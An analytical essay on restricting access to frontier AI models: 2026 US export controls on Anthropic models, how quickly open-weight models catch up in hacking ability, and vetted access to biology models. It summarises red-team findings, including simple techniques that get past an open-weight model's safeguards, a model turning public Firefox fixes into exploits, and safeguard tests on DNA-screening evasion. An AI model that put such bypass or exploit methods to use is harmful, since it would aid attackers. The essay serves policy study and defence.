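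Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February. The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic found that rival models could identify the same vulnerabilities. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

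### Is using a model an export?

Export controls are rules on what US companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can impose them through an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells a single company that it needs a license for certain transactions. It has often sent such letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national.

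Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, so it is a poor fit for a ban that also applied to people such as a nurse in Canada. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

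Even if the government may control these models, letting someone use one probably doesn't count as exporting it. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users send it text and get text back, without seeing its parameters or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

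The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic in Lawfare, calling the likely legal framework "facially plausible". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never settle the question.

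Members of both parties also criticized the procedure. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the law it cited. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

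### What defenders abroad lost

The interruption probably did little direct damage to security. Few defenders could have come to depend on Mythos 5 in three days, and the order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's foreign members could presumably keep using the older model. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their daily work had to stop or switch to another model. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports the complaint that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage.

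A long ban would matter more, though more for some software than for others. If Microsoft uses a reserve model to find a flaw in Windows, users in France get the patch even if the model can't be exported. But a French power company may also run control software that no American firm will ever search. To check it, the company or its supplier needs a capable model of its own. A ban therefore leaves other countries most exposed in the software that only they use.

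The episode also damaged trust. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers. If they switch to non-American models, American companies will have less control over who uses strong models and for what.

### A plan for countries without their own frontier models

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an August paper by two University of Surrey researchers, is the most detailed response to the ban. It argues that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defense and that the country that makes them can revoke this access within days. Almost no country can avoid this risk by building its own frontier model.

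The evidence on cost and concentration is strong. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and the 50 top-ranked models all come from those two countries. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much.

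The evidence that defenders need the best models is weaker. The paper cites a Google system that found a flaw in the widely used SQLite database in 2025, early enough for it to be fixed before attackers could use it. It also cites an IBM study in which organizations that used AI and automation extensively saved more than $2 million per breach. But that study covered security AI in general, and such organizations may have had better security anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't require a frontier model. They say the danger lies mostly in the future, since most successful attacks still exploit basic failures.

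Their advice to dependent countries follows from this:

- Use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback.
- Store the fallback model's parameters at home, with enough computing power to run it, and regularly practice switching over. They estimate the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Negotiate for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies, alone or as a group.
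- Keep paying for patching, monitoring and other basic security, which currently buys more protection than training a model would.

A second supplier helps against only some interruptions. Two American companies are both subject to the Commerce Department, and China could restrict its own companies' models too. A stored model, which the paper calls "a floor, not parity", would remain available if either government imposed restrictions, but it will usually be weaker than the best models and will become outdated.

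Woodward and Rogoyski ask countries that produce AI models to publish their criteria for restricting one. They also want allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders to keep access when everyone else loses it. In June the United States did nearly the opposite when it restored Mythos 5 to US organizations first.

The paper argues that the June ban may not have been a one-time mistake, even though the government reversed it within three weeks, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Kessler's testimony at the July hearing supports this. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

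The paper compares the situation with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why allies distrust assurances, but copying Europe's response would be harder with AI, because a navigation system remains useful for years after launch, while a country that wanted to keep up with frontier models would have to keep paying for new ones.

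### Who should choose the defenders

Before the government stepped in, Anthropic alone had decided who would get Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security objected in April that a private company was choosing which critical infrastructure to defend first, and that people harmed by a bad choice would have had no say in it. The essay calls this "not a choice a for-profit corporation should be allowed to make" in a democracy.

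Anthropic's choices are easier to defend on the basis of reach, because many of its first partners make operating systems, browsers, chips and cloud services that most other organizations depend on. A hospital with access to the model can find flaws in its own programs, while Microsoft can use it to make a single patch that protects every hospital that installs it. Even the Schneier essay calls it sensible to give the largest software makers early access, because they can patch before attackers catch up.

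However, prioritizing reach favors popular software over unusual software that lives may depend on. The essay mentions industrial control systems, medical devices and the programs of regional banks. A model probably finds fewer flaws in such software by itself, because its training data included less code of that kind, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that. The essay therefore recommends wider access for academics and specialists, such as control-systems engineers and experts in medical device security.

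Anthropic did not choose companies for Glasswing by reach alone, either. People all over the world use Chinese routers and phones, but Anthropic left out their makers, and those firms' disclosures grew far less. China's flaw-reporting law is a good security reason for the exclusion, but the exclusion also harms the firms' customers in other countries.

A company can make a sensible choice about who gets access to a model without having the right to make it for everyone else. The usual remedy is to give the decision to a government, but the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access concentrates power in both a few companies and US agencies. Officials could use export controls or model reviews to punish a company they dislike. Whatever Lutnick's motives were, the June order shows that this risk is real, because he could act through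 a private letter without giving a reason.

The Stimson Center would prioritize resilience through faster patching and better detection of attacks that exploit unknown flaws. It argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from this work, and points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The proposed cut is hard to justify during a surge in disclosed vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that access limits caused the neglect of resilience. Glasswing itself gave money to open-source security. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

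### Where the alternatives stand

In July, unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organizations got the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. By August, officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. It was unclear who the trusted partners were or whether foreign governments could qualify.

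Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that even "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", two of the framework's conditions for covering a model, had no clear definition. In September, a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. So far, the government's selection has been less transparent than Anthropic's, since Anthropic at least named its launch partners.

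A clearinghouse avoids part of the problem by sharing what a model finds. In July, the White House (2026) launched one called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run with industry. It collects and ranks vulnerability reports and coordinates scanning so that fewer teams search the same code. It was already receiving reports at launch. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) expected an early focus on banks and noted that the main legal protections for companies that share information ran only until September 30.

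Gold Eagle could help organizations that never get a reserve model, including foreign ones once a patch is public. But its records of unfixed flaws would be valuable to spies, and the June order gives the NSA a role in setting up Gold Eagle. The order does not bar the agency from using those flaws in its own operations, as the NSA did with EternalBlue.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. Trahan wants to put a civilian agency in charge, whose decisions the public can question. Auditors could test a company's reasons for withholding a model, but audits alone would not determine which defenders get it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the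 bill as pending in committee. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January.

The companies' own programs are the main source of public selection criteria. Google publishes the conditions for joining Fairwind, and Anthropic and OpenAI now take applications. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers and gives defenders certainty about access. Currently, a defender who meets a company's published conditions can lose access to the model if the government objects.

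## Open-weight models and how long a lead lasts

Vetting, safeguards and export orders can't restrict the use of a model once anyone can download its parameters. A held-back model's lead therefore ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model gains the same abilities. In 2026, open-weight models took about five months to catch up.

### Mythos Preview and its closest rivals

The most direct comparison is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models. The assessment uses ExploitBench, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each vulnerability, the model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points, starting with points for reaching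 the faulty code and crashing V8, then for reading and changing memory at will, and finally for running any code the attacker chooses.

The score is the percentage of available points, so Mythos Preview's 57.2 doesn't mean it completed 57 percent of the attacks. The table also includes results from a second test, in which models solve difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | Who could use it in July 2026 | ExploitBench score | Puzzles solved |
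|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | 57.2 | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7 | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1 | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21.4 | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview had a clear lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in writing browser exploits, but none in the puzzles. The two models were also close on other tests. Mosk cites an academic benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, on which Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the British government's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. Only the newer version did better.

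Both models date from April, so Anthropic's lead over its strongest competitor lasted weeks at most on some tasks. CAISI had turned off the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic put around their models, but the public versions kept them, so criminals did not get all of GPT-5.5's ability. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards.

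Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear, according to Ho's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Earlier progress would have predicted a model this good only around November. Competitors can beat the trend too, so being ahead of it is different from having a lead over them.

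### How far behind open-weight models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many months open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

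AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open-weight models lagged further behind in the 32-step attack, which requires long planning. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been the best of its time, so it lagged by more than seven months. AISI has fewer tests of long attacks and gives them less weight.

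The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, which may make up for some of the difference in skill.

None of these models had yet matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and neither did Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same tests. It never ran its own code through V8, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. The leading US models had also improved, averaging 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, so the gap in percentage points had widened since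 Mythos Preview (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But Kimi K3 did complete the simulated attack once in ten attempts, only three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so.

Z.ai narrowed the gap in August with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (September 29, 2026), said that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had its own restriction to justify, but CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

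The Chinese model does less well on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, shortly before Mythos Preview, so by this measure GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but didn't quite match it. Across all abilities, Epoch AI finds an average lag of only four months since January 2026, so catching up seems to be harder in hacking than in most other areas.

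The most recent measurement is of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters became available in November. In three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic gave to vetted defenders in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held while the abilities available to everyone have increased.

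These lags are measured from one release to the next. If a company uses a model internally for months before anyone outside knows of it, its real lead is longer by those months, but this helps defenders only if the company uses the extra time for defense.

### Reproducing the findings with weaker models

If small public models could already find the flaws that Mythos Preview found, there was never a lead to protect. An April experiment by the security company Aisle could not settle whether they could, because Aisle showed its models only the sections of code that contained the flaws.

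A small model could pass a test like Aisle's perfectly and still raise many false alarms when searching a whole program. In a program with 10,000 sections, one of which contains a serious flaw, a model that always flags the flawed section but also flags 5 percent of harmless ones would produce about 500 false alarms and one real finding. Someone would then have to tell them apart. Scanning the whole program is affordable at DeepSeek's rates, so a stronger model's advantage lies largely in checking its own findings. Like Aisle's test, ExploitBench leaves out the search. It gives the model a known flaw and its patch, and measures how well the model exploits the flaw.

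Tools can also make up for a weaker model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which models looked for flaws that let one user of a program open another's records. On a score that accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, GLM-5.2 got 39 percent and two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code got 37 and 28. Semgrep's own system, which guides a model through the search, got 53 to 61. Semgrep sells security tools and so has a commercial interest in this result, but the analytics company Graphistry found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 challenges, and Claude Opus with Graphistry's software solved 35.

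Attackers sometimes get the same hint that Aisle gave its models, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how far GLM-5.3 could get with such hints. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before users receive them in an update. The researchers gave the model a Firefox release and the changes made since. It picked out the security fixes, worked out the flaws they repaired and combined those flaws into an attack. The attack would have exposed every file on the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page. One such attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

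*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that the method worked on all six Firefox releases from September 17 to October 26 and took 12 to 48 hours each time. To escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, the model also had to find an unpublished flaw. It found one every time, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27 after the researchers reported it. The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. So an open-weight model could find at least one serious new flaw without a hint, in a browser whose makers had already fixed 271 flaws with the help of Mythos Preview.

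### How a lead closes

Competitors close a lead mainly through their own progress. Besides improving their models in general, they can train them specifically for hacking. Z.ai did this by having GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that models specialized for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). Withholding a model does little to slow this progress, although a company that also keeps quiet about the model avoids showing competitors that a certain ability is within reach. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Mythos Preview.

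A competitor can also copy a model by training on its answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry's researchers suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The suspicion is more plausible for GPT-5.5, because Opus 4.8 came out only 19 days before GLM-5.2, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them.

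Withholding a model makes it harder for competitors to copy by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. Blocking only the dangerous answers makes the dangerous skills harder to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking. If Moonshot copied Claude Fable 5, as US accusers allege, it would have seen few of that model's hacking answers, because the safeguards pass such requests to an older model. But Moonshot's next model caught up with Mythos 5 within months, so any such protection was brief.

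A thief can catch up with a developer in a day, while everyone else stays behind. The group that got into Mythos Preview in April could use the model's full hacking ability on the day Anthropic announced it, when every other outsider was still months behind. But if thieves copied the model's parameters and published them, everyone would have it at once.

Finally, another company may release what the first one holds back, so a reserve's effectiveness depends on the most permissive developer of an equally capable model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks before releasing the parameters under a license that lets anyone use and change them. Few patches reach users in two weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing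 the parameters. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so either the removal had little effect or the model would have been even better without it.

### How many flaws a six-month lead can close

A reserve model closes a flaw in time only if users install the patch before attackers get an equally capable model. Suppose the lead is six months, or 180 days. If developers need 90 days to fix a flaw, the time that people who report flaws customarily allow, and users need another 60 to install the patch, then defenders must find the flaw within the first 30 days. Any flaw they find later will still be open on some computers when the lead ends.

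To have a fix installed before the lead ends, defenders have to find the flaw by a deadline equal to the length of the lead minus the time it takes to write the fix and install it. The table shows the deadline for different values of these numbers.

| Case | Lead | Time to fix | Time to install | Last day to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 180 days | 90 days | 60 days | Day 30 |
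| Shorter lead | 120 days | 90 days | 60 days | None |
| Longer lead | 210 days | 90 days | 60 days | Day 60 |
| Faster fix | 180 days | 30 days | 60 days | Day 90 |
| Faster installation | 180 days | 90 days | 20 days | Day 70 |
| Faster fix and installation | 180 days | 30 days | 20 days | Day 130 |
| Fable 5's release ends the lead | 63 days | 90 days | 60 days | None |

The length of the lead matters most because it is the largest number. Cutting it by a third leaves no useful time, while cutting repair time by a third adds 30 days and cutting installation time by a third adds 20. Defenders have little influence over the lead but more over repair time, and a fix within 30 days, Anthropic's target for serious flaws, triples the useful period. A company that runs the affected software on its own computers can skip most of the wait for installation and use nearly the whole lead.

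A real program has somewhat less time than the starting point. Glasswing's launch partners were using Mythos Preview in March, and GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, between five and six months later. The last row is the pessimistic case, in which attackers get past Fable 5's safeguards as soon as the public can use the model. As long as those safeguards hold, the lead lasts until an open-weight model catches up.

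The best use of a short lead is to search as much code as possible for vulnerabilities in the first weeks, which is roughly what Glasswing's partners did. But receiving many reports at once lengthens the time to fix them, as the backlog in open-source projects shows, so searching faster gains little if nobody pays for repairs.

The calculation is too strict in one way, because finding a flaw late still reduces the danger. A flaw that defenders find on day 100 is closed on day 250, so attackers with the new model have 70 days to find and use it. If defenders had got the model only when attackers did, they could have closed it on day 330 at the earliest, giving attackers 150 days, more than twice as long. Some flaws also stay hidden from attackers who have an equal model, since repeated searches do not always turn up the same flaws.

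In another way it is too lenient, because it assumes that attackers can't use a flaw until they have a model as good as the defenders'. The Firefox experiment shows that a weaker model may be enough once the fix is public. For a flaw found on day 1, the dangerous time could be the 60 days between the patch's release and its installation, all within the lead. Faster installation therefore protects users even when it doesn't change which flaws meet the deadline. The researchers advise software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them and to avoid fixing flaws at the same time if an attacker could combine them.

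### Saxe's case against restriction

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that holding back the best models leaves defenders worse off. He says open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can strip out their refusals and train them further for hacking. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose owner watches for abuse and can block them. Restricting closed models therefore mainly hinders the defenders who would have used them.

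Saxe also expects defenders to gain more than attackers from the same model, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization by ordinary means, so AI helps them less. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt it quickly. Online fraud gives this argument some support, since tools for writing convincing fake messages have been available for years without transforming attackers' methods.

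Saxe would make closed models with strong hacking skills widely available, while monitoring their use and responding quickly to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, although he concedes this would help some attackers. He is more worried that companies in democracies will come to depend on Chinese models, which would then run commands on their servers. Stopping the spread of these abilities would in any case take more cooperation between the United States and China than he thinks possible.

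Supporters of a head start can answer that even a short lead lets defenders remove flaws for good, since no later model can exploit a flaw that users have patched. A few months is enough to fix many flaws in the most widely used software, although restriction looks pointless to Saxe when the lead is that short. Mosk interprets the Glasswing firms' record as a sign that defenders found some flaws before attackers did, but the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. The attack on Firefox also shows that enough flaws can remain for an attacker to use even after hundreds are removed.

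The two positions differ less than they seem to. Saxe's argument is strong against a permanent reserve, which would keep most defenders from the best tools long after attackers had found a substitute. It is weaker against a head start of a few months for companies whose patches reach everyone, because the attackers' substitute is worse during those months. When Saxe was writing, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. His argument that defenders adopt AI faster than attackers is also doubtful for hospitals and small companies, many of which take weeks to install an available patch. Saxe himself wants defenders to use AI to address such basic weaknesses, including outdated software, missing two-factor authentication and accounts with too many permissions.

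### What attackers used in 2026

Until the summer, attackers seem to have used AI mostly to do familiar things faster. Saxe cites reports in which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that AI mainly helped attackers research targets and deceive people. None of them described the sudden crisis that some supporters of restriction had expected.

There were already more serious cases. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work. This counts against Saxe's assumption that capable attackers avoid closed models, but Anthropic did detect the campaign, which supports his faith in monitoring. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese attackers had used largely autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen,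 a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, uses the case to call for more spending.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's parameters was close to a natural experiment. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out as an open-weight model in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public evidence of new harm. Then a wave of critical vulnerabilities, which some called "Black October", affected widely used products such as GitLab, and there were more reports of hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted to being nervous about it.

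Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal using the Firefox exploit would still have to bring victims to a prepared website. But the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence of what would have followed a release in April. By September the largest software makers had been fixing flaws with Mythos Preview for about half a year, and most of that work came after April. The wave in October doesn't show that attackers had caught up either, since defenders using the same kinds of models also find and publish flaws. Investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computers, so open-weight models may play a larger part in attacks than the public reports suggest.

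## Restricted biology models and defense against pathogens

A model that only defenders can use may achieve less in biology than in computer security, because protection against a disease, unlike a software patch, has to reach people one dose, test or mask at a time. OpenAI has offered such a model, GPT-Rosalind, to approved research organizations since April 16, 2026.

### What GPT-Rosalind does

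GPT‑Rosalind helps scientists search the literature, analyze genetic data, find promising drugs and plan experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the model's first customers. In a test with unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above 95 percent of human experts at predicting what an RNA sequence does. A scientist usually can't tell which of ten attempts is best, so this result overstates how well the model would perform in practice.

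GPT-Rosalind's advantage over OpenAI's public models is small. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a June version built on GPT-5.5, which was already public. The new version scored 27.5 percent on a test of drug chemistry, compared with 25.1 for GPT-5.5, and 63.2 percent on questions about real laboratory work, compared with 55.8. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), it did worse on virology and biological threats than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing to answer. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind in those areas.

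GPT-Rosalind differs from the public models mainly in answering advanced biology questions that they refuse, so it is not a reserve model in the way Claude Mythos Preview was. The program is closer to the tiered access that AI companies use for hacking abilities.

### Vetting in place of refusals

OpenAI still trains GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But it relies mainly on vetting applicants, checking whether they do legitimate research with a public benefit, supervise that research properly and can keep the model away from unauthorized people. OpenAI doesn't use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model writes them, as it does with its flagship models. It looks for signs of misuse afterward and can withdraw access. As with Glasswing, the company may learn of misuse by an approved user only after the model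 has helped.

Scientific credentials don't prove good intentions. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Vetting an organization also doesn't vet everyone who works there, so OpenAI requires customers to have controls against misuse by their staff.

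Access has widened quickly. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply. On May 29, OpenAI added selected US and allied government partners and began to fund access for vetted developers of defensive tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, among the partners. Applications opened to eligible organizations worldwide in June, and US university labs got a sponsored plan in October.

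OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access as of November. The Discovery level covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research level has fewer restrictions, but only some of the organizations approved for it can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Many customers at both levels develop ordinary drugs, so most use of the model probably has little to do with defense against attacks.

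### Which defenses a stronger model could speed up

Covid-19 vaccines show where the time goes. The table uses dates that Moderna and US regulators published for the company's vaccine.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna and US government scientists settle the design | January 13 | 0 |
| First batch for human trials is ready | February 7 | 25 |
| First volunteer gets a dose | March 16 | 63 |
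| Large trial begins | July 27 | 196 |
| First results from the large trial | November 16 | 308 |
| US emergency authorization | December 18 | 340 |

Scientists settled the vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome, so even a perfect model could have saved at most a few days at that step. A model could help choose trial sites, analyze results and prepare documents for regulators. It couldn't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster, and the large trial had to run until enough volunteers caught the disease to show whether the vaccine worked.

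CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. A company that repeated Moderna's schedule would use 63 of those days before the first injection. The plan therefore depends on work done in advance, including prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and trial networks that are ready to start. Once a vaccine is available, people still need to get it. A year after Covid vaccination began, just over half the world's population had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

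A stronger model could help more with a pathogen for which scientists don't know how to design a vaccine. They have tried for four decades to develop an HIV vaccine without success. They could design the Covid vaccine quickly partly because they had already spent years studying related coronaviruses.

Drugs usually take even longer. OpenAI puts the average time from discovering a biological target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Pfizer's Covid pill took almost two years from the publication of the virus's genome, even though the company's chemists could build on work from the SARS outbreak of 2003. A model could suggest new molecules or existing drugs worth testing, but doctors would still have to test them in patients. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that had been in use for decades, was one of the most useful early treatments for Covid, but doctors did not know that it reduced deaths until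 a large British trial reported its results in June 2020.

Detection includes noticing an outbreak and testing individual patients. A model could search hospital records and genetic data from sewage for unusual patterns, but someone has to collect the samples and pay for regular sequencing. Scientists can design a test for a new virus within days. In early 2020, however, many US laboratories lost weeks because the government's first test kits were faulty.

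Protective equipment needs the least help from AI. A good respirator filters out airborne germs even if no one has identified them yet. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI hopes that AI will help improve respirators and technologies for cleaning indoor air. But hospitals that ran short of protective equipment in 2020 needed factories and stockpiles more than better designs.

Among defenses against pathogens, screening DNA orders is the most like software security. Companies that make DNA can check each order for known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. A model could help improve the screening software, and every supplier could install the update. But customers could still turn to a supplier that doesn't screen, and strong models can help people evade the checks. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tests models for this ability. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release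 Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship refused every request for help evading screening when its normal safeguards were on. With the separate biology filters off, an early version refused only 2 percent of these requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them even without the filters.

### Before and after an attack

After an attack, a reserve model could plausibly save days by interpreting the first samples or helping to solve a production problem. If an outbreak doubled every five days, for example, stopping it ten days earlier would mean a quarter as many infections. But the pathogen would already be spreading by the time the model was used, and having a stronger model than the attacker doesn't reliably stop it. This is a serious weakness of a permanent reserve in biology.

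Preparation is a better use because defenders can finish slow work before anyone is ill, and the results can remain useful after attackers get an equal model. Clean air in a school, for example, reduces infections whichever model an attacker used. However, testing a prototype vaccine or refitting buildings takes much longer than a lead of a few months. With a six-month lead, defenders could improve screening software and begin other projects, but they would finish most of those after the lead had ended.

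The best argument for reserving the most capable biology models for defense is that vaccine researchers have to ask many of the same questions as someone making a weapon. If a public model refuses to answer them, vetted access gives the researchers the answers without giving them to everyone. Withholding the answers also matters more than in computer security, because society can't quickly repair the damage from a successful attack. Attackers also need laboratories and materials, which may give defenders extra time.

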